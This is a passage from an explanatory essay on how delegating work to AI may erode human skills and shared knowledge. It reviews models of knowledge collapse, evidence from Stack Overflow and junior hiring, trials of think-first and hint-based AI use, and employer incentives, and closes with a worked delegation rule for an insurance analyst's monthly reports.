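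The earring is still a harder case than spinning wool. It first tells each new wearer to take it off, and its advice in the story is always right, so keeping it on must be a mistake. Someone who thinks nothing is lost could reply that Alexander could just as easily have left that detail out. A better objection is that a person who can't multiply can still decide whether to marry, whom to trust and what to spend her life on, while the wearer eventually can't. Aylsworth and Castro's argument about examining one's own values applies directly to the wearer, though it hardly applied to the claims reports.

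So for arithmetic, claims reports and most other work that people hand to AI, losing an ability that nobody will ever need again seems no great loss. But it is hard to know that nobody will need it. Until people have good evidence that a system won't fail and doesn't need checking, they can't assume they are in the situation Alexander's story describes.

### How good advice could destroy shared knowledge

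Forster doesn't explain how a whole society came to understand so little. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes one way this could happen even if everyone makes sensible choices.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works or what a bond is, is useful to everybody. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's plans, concerns one case. Each kind is worth more when a person has the other. A doctor who notes every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it, so they assume that context-specific knowledge alone is worth nothing.

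The model then works as follows:

1. A person makes an effort to understand her own case. As a by-product, she produces a little general knowledge, which her community pools and hands on.
2. She decides how much effort to make by what it does for her own case. Her contribution to the pool is too small to affect her, so she ignores the good it does others.
3. AI advises her on her case. The better the advice, the less she gains from her own effort, so she makes less.
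4. Everyone else does the same, and the community adds less to its general knowledge. Meanwhile new diseases and new financial products make the old knowledge out of date.
5. With less general knowledge, understanding her own case is worth less to her, so she makes less effort still.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's estimates. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of a person's knowledge of her own case. P(X) and P(Y) are the chances that each estimate is close enough to be useful. Then

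payoff = b × P(X) + c × P(X) × P(Y) − effort^α / α

Y = starting precision + learning rate × effort + AI precision

next period's X = 1 / [drift + 1 / (X + pooled learning)]

In the payoff, b is the value of general knowledge alone and c is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term is the amount that effort subtracts from the payoff. Pooled learning is proportional to everybody's effort and to the size of the community that shares what it learns. Drift is how much the world changes from one period to the next. AI precision appears only in the equation for Y, so in the basic model AI adds nothing directly to general knowledge.

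The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for extra effort falls by 1%. In this model it equals 1/(α − 1). If it is above 4, knowledge collapse becomes possible, meaning that once general knowledge falls below some level, it keeps shrinking until none is left.

The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain scarce knowledge with the effort people choose to make. If knowledge (X) halves, keeping it at its new level takes only a quarter as much effort. With an elasticity of 3, people cut their effort to about 35%, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, they cut it to about 18%, which is too little, so knowledge shrinks again.

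This worked example uses invented settings. A decision is worth 1 if both judgements are right and 0 otherwise, so b is 0 and c is 1. The elasticity is 5, the starting precision is 1 and the drift is 0.25. A unit of effort adds 4 to a person's precision about her own case, and a unit from everyone adds 100 to the shared pool. The table gives the long-run result for a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge. Welfare is the average payoff.

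| AI precision | Effort (no AI = 100) | General judgement right | Specific judgement right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100 | 92% | 76% | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 88% | 79% | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 79% | 81% | 0.64 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 65% | 83% | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% | 83% | 0 |

A moderately accurate AI system makes people better off, because they save effort and lose little general knowledge. Welfare peaks at a precision of about 0.4. Above about 0.67, people are worse off than they were without AI, although each person would still do worse by refusing the advice. At about 0.89, the community passes the tipping point, and nobody has the general knowledge to use the AI's advice, even though its advice on each case is slightly better than before.

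The collapse is sudden only in the sense that a small improvement in AI changes where the community ends up. The community could take many periods to get there, and the early ones might look fine.

Even with AI below that level of accuracy, a community can collapse if it starts with too little general knowledge. It has to start with enough to get the general judgement right about 16% of the time if the AI's precision is 0.7, and about 34% of the time if it is 0.85. Better AI therefore makes it harder to recover from a war, a purge of experts or anything else that destroys knowledge.

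If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap, and general knowledge declines smoothly as AI improves. Even then, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the starting precision, welfare peaks and then falls towards zero as the AI's precision grows without limit. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a separate model by Baumann and colleagues, with different assumptions, in which welfare can also fall below its pre-AI level.

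### Making AI less accurate on purpose

If welfare peaks at a moderate accuracy, a regulator could try to keep AI there. Acemoglu and colleagues consider adding random noise to its advice, which they call garbling. When AI is accurate enough to threaten collapse, their best policy is to first ban AI advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows AI only up to the accuracy at which welfare peaks. A community that still has enough general knowledge can skip the ban, while one that has lost nearly all of it might not recover even with the ban.

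The calculation leaves out some large harms. It ranks policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so any finite number of years without AI counts for nothing, though those years would matter to people who needed good medical advice during them. The regulator would also have to know where the peak and the tipping point are. In the worked example, a cap of 0.88 avoids collapse, but a cap of 0.9 causes it.

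In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) doubt that anyone could enforce a general cap. No developer wants to make its own product worse, and countries would struggle to agree on a limit or verify compliance. They think rules for individual professions are more realistic, since several professions already restrict how people give advice.

They prefer the model's other remedy, which is to pool human knowledge better. In the model, a larger sharing community always has higher welfare and collapses only at a higher level of AI accuracy. In very large communities, though, that tipping point rises slowly, by about the same amount with each doubling in size.

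How people pool knowledge also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. If such a system updates too quickly, no training method reliably improves learning across many different settings. Systems trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse in at least one respect. A public forum for each profession may therefore do more good than one AI system that summarises everything.

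Somebody would also have to pay for the pooling. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer argues that the economy already rewards private, personalised predictions far more than replication and public reasoning. Fetzer wants universities and public agencies to reward people for verifying claims as well as making new ones. Fetzer is offering an opinion about what drives markets, not testing the model, but the opinion fits the model's assumption that people ignore what they contribute to others.

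### Would people really stop making an effort?

An elasticity above 4 is high. If the reward for effort fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by more than a third. Nobody, including Acemoglu and colleagues, has measured this elasticity for any profession, so the claim on social media that their paper proves AI will destroy human knowledge is wrong.

Kallel and El Louadi expect people's responses to vary. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, can face lawsuits, and often care about doing the work well. People may quickly stop making an effort when nobody monitors it and they only want the result. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will erode knowledge but not eliminate it in professions with mandatory training.

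Professional norms probably protect a minimum of knowledge. A doctor must train to get a licence, but the licence doesn't determine how hard she thinks about a case after AI has suggested a diagnosis. The Polish endoscopists were all highly experienced and answerable for their patients. If the drop in their unaided detection was real, neither their experience nor their accountability prevented it.

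Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how much people contribute to shared knowledge as their employers introduce AI at different times. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, and expect the second group to matter more for collapse. They admit that such a study would capture short-run responses, while the model depends on long-run ones. Their measure describes how effort responds to AI's accuracy, but the model's threshold of 4 applies to how effort responds to its reward, so a result above 4 would not by itself show that a profession is in danger.

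Another objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that everyone in the model is alike and makes a single choice about effort, so when AI reduces the reward for learning, everyone responds together. Real communities include older people who have finished building their own careers and spend their time passing on what they know. They help others directly, so better AI advice on their own cases gives them no reason to stop. Robbins takes the idea from research on human evolution, which found that in every population studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive.

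Adding these "grandmothers" to the model gives the pool of general knowledge a constant inflow, so the community can no longer settle at zero knowledge. Robbins is right about this, and the mathematics is the same as in one of Acemoglu and colleagues' extensions.

But the community can still settle at a low level. Suppose, with the earlier settings, that AI precision rises to 3 and the grandmothers supply about 1% of the general knowledge the whole community used to produce. People would get the general judgement right 56% of the time, compared with 92% before AI. A larger group of grandmothers would do much better.

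Today's senior experts learned before AI could do their work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) calls them a stock that society is drawing down, and argues that much of the present gain from AI depends on their judgement. If their replacements learn less on the job, Robbins's inflow will shrink a generation later.

### When AI makes the discoveries

The basic model also assumes that new general knowledge comes only from human effort, which is no longer true in some fields. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 AI system that discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing. They also cite newer systems that prove theorems with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof.

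Kallel and El Louadi object to the assumption, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures became a resource for all of biology. They add that AI can also make human effort more productive. A doctor with an hour to spare might never write up an unusual case for a journal, but might if AI produced the first draft. People could then share more with less effort.

The synthetic-data extension of Acemoglu and colleagues covers part of this objection. It adds a flow of general knowledge that AI produces without human effort:

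next period's X = 1 / [drift + 1 / (X + pooled learning + synthetic knowledge)]

With this term, general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces human effort and leaves general knowledge lower than it would otherwise be. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic knowledge can't fully replace human knowledge.

That conclusion is correct but understates the extension's importance. In the worked example with an AI precision of 0.9, knowledge disappeared. Before AI, human effort added about 9.5 units of precision to the pool each period. If AI supplied just 1 unit, about a tenth of that, people would get the general judgement right 83% of the time instead of never. Human effort would be only 7% of its old level, yet welfare would be 0.69, higher than in any row of the table.

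How far this applies outside mathematics depends on how easily results can be checked. Acemoglu and colleagues think that AI can produce truly new results in games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs because a machine can test each one. No comparable tool can check whether a new rule for spotting fraudulent claims is fair, or whether a treatment will still help patients ten years later. In such fields people have to collect evidence slowly, and an AI system trained on its own untested output may get worse.

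Even in mathematics, people need to know the field to turn a correct proof into knowledge they can use. Mathematicians who know a field can simplify an AI's proof and build on it. If nobody knew the field, there might be thousands of proved theorems and no one who could say which mattered. Brookings expects AI to be good at solving problems within an established framework and worse at noticing that researchers are asking the wrong question. It counts AlphaFold as a success on a problem that people had already framed, so successes like it don't show who would choose the next problems.

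AI's discoveries also conflict with the basic model's odd assumption that AI can advise a doctor about a patient but can't tell her how the disease works. Existing systems do both. If AI supplied both general and specific judgements, a person could make good decisions without either kind of knowledge, and the collapse of human knowledge would not lower welfare as the model measures it. The danger would shift from useless advice to advice that nobody could check, as in Asimov's story, or manage without, as in Forster's.

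### What happened to Stack Overflow

The best evidence that people contribute less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. A programmer who fixes an unusual bug benefits mainly from the working software, but writing up the answer helps anyone who later has the same bug. The site therefore closely matches the model's pool of general knowledge.

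Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, who found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured the fall against similar sites and against places where people had limited access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in online forums can't easily explain it. Activity has kept falling since. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

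This supports the claim that people share less when AI answers their questions, but not that programmers know less or that anyone's software is worse. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company documents. Some of it may return to the public through later AI models trained on those chats, though people would then depend on whichever company held the records.

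Some of the questions people no longer post had already been answered. If thousands of beginners now ask ChatGPT how to sort a list, the public loses almost nothing. It would be more worrying if programmers stopped posting answers about new tools and new kinds of fault, because AI may have no earlier answers to draw on.

Kallel and El Louadi also describe findings that would count against the collapse theory. Sharing might hold steady in fields that use a lot of AI, once researchers allow for conversations that have moved elsewhere. People might use the time they save to work on harder problems in public. Or AI might add at least as much general knowledge as it displaces. The last is most plausible in fields such as mathematics, where a machine can check results.

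### Who trains the next experts?

A public website can store only what people can write down. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully explain it, and beginners learn it by working beside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens to this kind of learning when machines take over routine tasks.

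People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert needs a fixed number of routine tasks done, and machines can do some of them. She hires novices for the rest, one for each unit of work. Each novice learns from that expert and has exactly her level of skill in the next period. Novices have no money to pay for training, so they work in exchange for it.

Only the better experts end up with novices. If each of them trains more than one, the best methods spread and the next generation is more skilled on average. In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of

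(tasks per expert − automated tasks)^θ

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when there are more exceptionally skilled people to learn from.

Suppose an expert needs 2.7 units of routine work, machines do 1 of them, and θ is 0.5. Each active expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30% a generation (1.7^0.5 ≈ 1.30). If AI raises the automated part to 1.3 units, each expert trains only 1.4 novices, and growth falls to about 18% (1.4^0.5 ≈ 1.18).

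Output rises at first, because the machines are better at routine tasks than novices. If they are twice as good, output jumps by about 36% when firms adopt the technology, before subtracting the cost of the machines. But the economy then grows more slowly than it would have without the machines. It stays ahead for three more generations, falls behind in the fourth, and never catches up.

In this example, every novice still finds work, but the best experts now need fewer of them, so more novices learn from less skilled experts. A government would not detect this problem by counting entry-level jobs.

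Several assumptions make the loss look larger or more certain than it may be in practice. Real novices don't copy their mentors exactly, and some tasks teach much more than others. If AI takes only the tedious ones, novices might spend more time on work that teaches them something. The basic model also fixes how much work one expert can oversee. If AI let the best experts run more projects, they might take on more novices, and Ide finds that such technology raises growth. Afrouzi and colleagues find that moderately productive technology can increase workers' skill by creating new tasks they can learn from.

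AI itself might also pass on some tacit knowledge. In an August 2025 version of the paper, Ide found that AI assistants could make up part of the loss by helping people who missed early training. But the assistants could also give juniors less reason to learn by doing the work. The call-centre workers in Brynjolfsson's study kept some of their gains during AI outages, which suggests that the helpful effect is possible, at least in routine work.

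Some evidence supports the model's starting assumption that novices learn by being near experts. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a large company that closed some of its offices and later called people back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

Evidence that AI is already breaking this link is mixed. Brookings cites payroll data from millions of American workers showing that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 16% relative to other workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Brookings also cites a study of 280,000 firms, which found that those that adopted generative AI cut junior hiring sharply compared with those that did not, mostly by leaving posts unfilled.

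Other things besides AI also affect hiring, and some employers are still hiring many graduates and interns. Fortune (2026) reports that vacancies on Handshake, a job site for recent graduates, are 12% below their level before the pandemic. But it also reports that Salesforce is hiring 1,000 graduates and interns, and that Amazon planned to take on 11,000 software engineering interns in 2026, about as many as in earlier years. McKinsey describes a March 2026 survey of roughly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, in which nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease.

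A third of employers in the same survey said AI had already reduced the basic tasks that juniors learn from. Both answers can be true, and together they resemble Ide's model, in which novices keep their jobs but learn less from them. A firm that notices this has little reason to fix it alone, since the people it trains can leave for a competitor. Brookings calls this a coordination failure, because if every firm relies on hiring experts whom others trained, there will eventually be none to hire.

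## How to choose a rule for delegating

The analyst can choose which of her own tasks to give to AI, though not how her industry trains people. She will do better to decide in advance, for each type of task, because on a busy afternoon she will nearly always find a reason to delegate.

### Does the output matter, or the practice?

In The Guardian's *Should You Use AI for a Task?* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, suggests distinguishing tasks done for the result from tasks done for practice as a starting point. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Daniel Miessler. A forklift makes sense for someone whose job is to move heavy things, but not at the gym, where nobody needs the weights moved. Schneier assigns his students policy memos for practice, so a student who has AI write them wastes their tuition. A company that commissions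 an equipment manual usually just needs the text.

This works well for homework, but most paid work is partly practice. A commenter on Schneier's essay gave the example of a programmer who fixes a bug by thinking it through and also learns how the rest of the code works. Similarly, the insurer needs the analyst's claims report, and she gets practice from writing it.

For a mixed task, she can ask why she would ever need the skill again:

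1. **To check AI's work.** Does she answer for the result, and would she spot a mistake if she no longer did such work herself?
2. **To work when AI fails.** How long could the task wait, and how long would she need to relearn it?
3. **For its own sake.** Would she want to be able to do it even if nobody needed her to?

If the answer to all three is no, and nobody is relying on her to keep the skill or teach it, she can delegate freely. Formatting the report's charts probably falls into this group. Otherwise, what she should practise depends on why she is keeping the skill. To check drafts, she has to recognise a bad explanation, but her writing speed hardly matters. To cover for an outage, she also needs speed, so she should sometimes practise against a deadline. If she simply enjoys the work, she can do as much of it as she likes.

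### Splitting one piece of work

She doesn't have to give the same answer for a whole report. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, divides scholarly writing into seven tasks and suggests a starting point for each. Most of them have a counterpart in a claims report:

| Task | In a claims report | Fourie's starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Putting settled content into sentences | Describing how the company counts claims | Often fine to delegate |
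| Making a vague idea explicit | Saying for the first time why claims rose | Builds skill in learning and discovery |
| Producing alternatives | Listing other possible causes | Useful only with a way to compare them |
| Revising and criticising | Looking for holes in the explanation | A good place to combine person and AI |
| Selecting and verifying | Checking the chosen cause against the figures | The author remains accountable |
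| Designing the narrative | Deciding what to put first and what to stress | Part of the author's judgement |
| Practising deliberately | Writing a report partly to stay able to | Today's report can't show its value |

Fourie also recommends that, before asking AI for a draft, an author write down the question, her main claim, the evidence, what she thinks caused what, and what she is unsure of. These notes needn't be elegant, and AI can then improve the language and criticise the argument. An author who reads AI's draft first may judge every other explanation by how much it resembles that draft.

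Some evidence supports this worry. Fourie cites an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 people, in which an AI writing assistant favoured one side of a public question. People who saw its suggestions ended up about 0.4 points closer to that side on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. Warning them beforehand made no measurable difference. But the experiment measured opinions on a public question, not findings about insurance claims, and Fourie describes the whole sequence as a defensible heuristic that still needs testing.

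The tasks are also hard to separate when the argument is difficult. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argues that writers discover an argument's details, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. Fourie largely accepts this, and thinks wording and judgement affect each other least in a standard description of a method and most in an original argument from uncertain evidence. The analyst therefore risks little by delegating the paragraph on how the company counts claims, but should be more careful with the one on why claims rose.

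### The case for never writing with AI

The New York Times columnist Bret Stephens (2026), in *I'm Begging You*, rejects any such division. He tells readers not to let AI organise their notes, suggest an opening sentence or answer a perfunctory email. He doesn't think editing an AI draft makes it one's own. He accepts that AI will soon write better than people, if it doesn't already, but he argues that writing forces people to think, and that dull office memos exercise the same "intellectual muscle" as the writing that matters.

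Research on schools supports part of this. Fourie cites a meta-analysis of 56 experiments in which writing about a subject improved pupils' learning by an average of about 0.30 standard deviations. This result doesn't show that pupils must compose every sentence themselves. Stephens also offers no evidence that writing memos keeps people able to write anything harder.

Critics of a total ban reply that people can use AI selectively. Someone who works out her own argument, asks AI to attack it and rejects most of the suggestions may think harder than she would have alone. Another reader of Schneier's essay recommends using AI only as a critic. The cover-letter trials are also evidence against a total ban, because people who practised with AI later wrote better letters without it. A ban also burdens some people far more than others. Fourie describes a researcher with good data who needs three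 hours to write a page of English that a native speaker writes in one.

These replies are convincing as objections to a ban for everyone. Still, selective use requires a person to decide again and again whether a task is an exception, and Stephens's rule has the advantage of avoiding those decisions.

### Can people tell useful difficulty from wasted effort?

Tim Requarth, who writes about AI in science, doubts that people can tell when it is useful to keep struggling with a task. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, he describes a scientist struggling with a page of research aims. The scientist may be tired, may not have found the right words, or may have a gap in the reasoning. Struggling on is most useful when there is a gap in the reasoning, but all three feel the same at the time.

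Requarth cites research showing that people judge their own learning badly. In one study, people learned to recognise painters' styles much better when different painters' works were mixed together than when they studied one painter at a time. Yet 78% thought studying one at a time had worked as well or better. Requarth adds that expertise in a subject doesn't make someone an expert on their own state of mind.

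This is a serious objection to rules that depend on how the work feels, such as "delegate only the tedious parts". It is much weaker against a rule based on the type of task, the date or the time spent. For example, the analyst could work on an explanation for 20 minutes before consulting AI, whether or not the struggle seems useful.

Requarth suggests protecting people's training years, building some friction into AI tools, and encouraging scientists to talk openly about what they delegate. His graduate programme voted to prohibit AI in thesis proposals and dissertations to show students that it valued the work, though it knew it could not really enforce the ban. He calls this a bet, and it is untested advice.

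### Attempting first and consulting after

Two trials have tested rules that make people start a task without AI. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 university students to improve a product. Some worked without ChatGPT, some used it freely, and some had to produce their own ideas before using it to develop them. Everyone then invented a new product without AI.

The students who used ChatGPT freely were the most creative on the first task, but on the second they did no better than those who had never had it. Students who thought first gained nothing on the first task and did best on the second. Comparing only the assisted work would therefore have led to the wrong rule. But the think-first students also had guidance on what to use ChatGPT for, so thinking first may not explain their whole advantage.

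In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) found that the result depends on how much time people have. They gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write an essay recommending a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use AI for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

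With 30 minutes, people who began alone wrote better essays, and those who had AI from the start remembered less of the documents. With 10 minutes, people who had AI from the start wrote better essays. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions. Zhi and colleagues didn't measure what people could do afterwards, so the trial doesn't show that starting alone preserves skill. It does show that starting alone leads to worse essays when time is short, which is also when the analyst will most want to break the rule.

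Attempting a task first may suit her better than it suits her new colleague. Fourie notes that true beginners often learn more from worked examples than from unguided attempts, while people with some preparation can benefit from struggling before getting help.

### Asking for hints, and planning before asking

The school trial in Turkey supports giving hints rather than answers. A newer trial suggests that people may not need a strict ban on answers. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave British adults an assistant for fraction problems that offered guidance by default and a full solution only on explicit request. Fewer than 40% of those with the basic version requested a solution. The group with that version later solved 62% of the test problems unaided, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI, a difference small enough to be chance.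 The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate loss is still possible.

Another approach is to make people plan before AI produces anything, as in the October 2026 trial by Kewenig and colleagues. The software showed the planning group questions about their document's readers, purpose and depth, then options for analysis, structure and points to consider.

The workers who planned spent about 28 minutes on the document, compared with 16 for the others. An AI system scored their documents about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and human raters who read a sample also preferred them. The next document came without planning questions, and both groups took about 11 minutes on it, but the workers who had planned before still wrote slightly better documents and gave AI clearer instructions.

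Three days later, 65% of the planners could name the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of the others. Only 159 people returned for that test, and remembering a topic is easy. Nobody wrote unaided, so the trial supports planning only for assisted work. The habit also did not always last. On the second document, 37% of the people who had used the planning questions just pasted in the wording of the task, not much lower than the 44% among the others.

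### Reserving some work to do unaided

Nobody has run a trial of the most direct rule, which is to do a fixed share of tasks without AI. The figures for it come from a simulation. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a model much like Huang and Vishnoi's, except that people also delegate more when those around them do. With AI's ability set at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, human skill settled at these levels:

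| Share of tasks done without AI | Long-run skill (full skill = 1) |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

In Park and colleagues' simulation, people keep more than half of their full skill only if they do about 40% of their tasks unaided. A 20% rule leaves them with 92% more skill than they would have had with no rule, but that is still less than a third of full skill. The results therefore don't support the paper's claim that a 20% rule preserves the majority of human capability.

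The simulation's exact numbers are not very reliable, because of how Park and colleagues match the model to real data. They treat the share of pilots who failed a task as if it were the average pilot's loss of skill, and they turn a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a 30% decline. The simulation's more useful lesson is that a token amount of practice may achieve little if AI is very good and people are free to delegate everything else.

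Aviation has a precedent for practicing without automation. According to Park and colleagues, two safety notices from the US Federal Aviation Administration, SAFO 13002 and SAFO 17007, recommend that pilots fly manually more often while cruising, when their workload is low. Park and colleagues compare this to mandatory practice, but the notices only recommend it. Manual flying may also miss the skill most at risk. Among the pilots Casner and colleagues tested, that skill was navigating rather than handling the controls. A pilot who takes the controls while the computer still works out the route gets little practice at navigating. Similarly, the analyst would gain little from typing out a report whose explanation AI had already supplied.

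### Testing without AI and keeping a record

Regular unaided tests can reveal a loss of skill, and they are also practice, since recalling something strengthens memory of it, as Fourie notes. Assisted work can't replace these tests. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game scored by how many of 64 discs a player holds at the end. Players with AI help averaged 27 discs, and those without it averaged 22. But the players who did best with help tended to do worse when they played without it (a correlation of −0.31).

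Keeping a record of AI use might also help. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, some of the people who had the assistant got a short message after each problem describing how they had used AI, what that meant for their practice and something to notice about their own understanding. They asked for full answers on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for those who had the assistant without the messages, and later solved 66% of the test problems unaided, compared with 60%. Both differences only just passed the planned statistical tests.

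The messages seem to have helped mainly by making people less likely to ask for one full answer after another. After getting a full answer, people without messages asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had them. Maier and colleagues also tried giving 10 points for a correct answer reached without much help and only 1 point after a full solution. People then used AI less, but neither how often they took full answers nor how well they did on the test changed significantly. The points were worth no money, so a real bonus might work better. The experiment covered a single session, and a log the analyst keeps herself may be easier to ignore than a message on the screen.

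### Why employers may invest too little

An employer has to weigh the same things but has different incentives. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI usually does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. Involving a worker in the task lowers output now but leaves her better able to take over when the AI fails. If workers can't leave, the firm involves its least skilled workers most, because they have the most room to improve.

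But workers can leave, and they take their skill with them. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market therefore won't pay for training that is just as useful at other firms. Suppose that keeping an analyst in practice takes 50 hours of her working time and will later save whoever employs her 80 hours of rework. If there is an even chance that she leaves before then, her employer can expect to get only 40 hours back, so it won't give her the time to practice. The practice would save more time than it takes, but half of the expected saving would go to another firm.

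Singh and colleagues find that mobility can also lead firms to offer more practice. When firms pay similar wages, workers may choose the job that teaches them more, so a firm can attract them by offering practice. This motive is strongest for people who are already nearly as good as AI, because extra skill is worth most to them in the job market. The experienced analyst might then get her practice while her new colleague gets less. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, firms invest less in their skills than they would if nobody could leave. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured which case is more common.

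A worker can also lose out if she is the only one on her team who practises. If her colleagues delegate everything and each produce 25 reports a month to her 20, her manager may notice only that she wrote five fewer. Similarly, Schneier's students feel they will look bad beside classmates who use AI, so even those who would prefer not to use it feel they have no choice.

An employer can fix this within a team by giving everyone the same rule and counting unaided work as part of the job. Singh and colleagues list existing approaches such as AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases to handle before gaining access to AI, and having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. These examples show that such rules are practical, but not that they preserve skill. The rules also don't stop rivals from hiring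 the people a firm has trained. A professional body could reduce that problem by requiring staff at every firm to practise unaided.

### A rule for 20 reports a month

Suppose the analyst takes over the reports for 20 branches, one for each branch every month. She answers for what they say, so she needs the skill mainly to check AI's drafts. Delegating a report saves her an hour. She might divide the work like this:

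| Reports a month | How she does them | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Writes them unaided | None |
| 4 | Spends 20 minutes on her own explanation, then has AI draft and criticise | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 12 | Has AI draft them, then checks the explanation against the figures | 12 hours |

She still saves 14 hours 40 minutes of a possible 20 hours. No study shows that four unaided reports a month are enough. She chooses four because she can spare the time and because they add up to 12 a quarter, which is enough for a rough test.

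She picks the four at random, two from the branches where claims changed most and two from the rest, so that she can't keep choosing the easy ones. She writes them before the others, while she still has time to think.

Each quarter, a colleague marks the 12 unaided reports blind, mixed with 12 of her old ones of similar difficulty. Each report gets a mark out of 100 for finding the change that matters, another for testing explanations and a third for clear writing. If the marks for single reports typically vary by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is

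standard error = 10 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 4.1 points

If her skill hadn't changed, any one of the three averages would fall by 8 points or more only about once in 40 quarters. After a single month, with just four new reports, she would need a fall of more than 11 points to be equally sure.

Each month, the colleague also adds one wrong explanation to each of two AI drafts. Before the reports go out, the colleague removes any that she missed. If she normally catches nine in ten, she has less than a 2% chance of missing three or more of the six added in a quarter.

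She should decide beforehand which results would change the rule:

- If her marks for finding changes or testing explanations fall by 8 points, or she misses three planted mistakes, she writes eight reports unaided each month for the next quarter.
- If only her marks for clear writing fall, she can leave the rule alone, because she doesn't need elegant prose to check a draft.
- If all her results hold up for a year, she can try two unaided reports a month, though it will then take her six months to collect 12.
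- If she skips more than one of the 12 in a quarter, for whatever reason, she should ask her manager to schedule the time or choose a number she will actually keep to.
- If the company sets up a specialist team to check the reports, her main reason for the rule is gone, and she need only keep enough skill to cope with an outage.

Her new colleague needs a rule that requires far more unaided work. The colleague could start by reading several of her old reports with the reasoning explained, then write reports alone and have her correct them. The colleague could begin using AI drafts once ten reports in a row have met her standard. Since the colleague has no earlier work to compare with, she can compare the colleague's progress with her own first reports, which are still on file and give a rough idea of how fast a beginner improves without AI.
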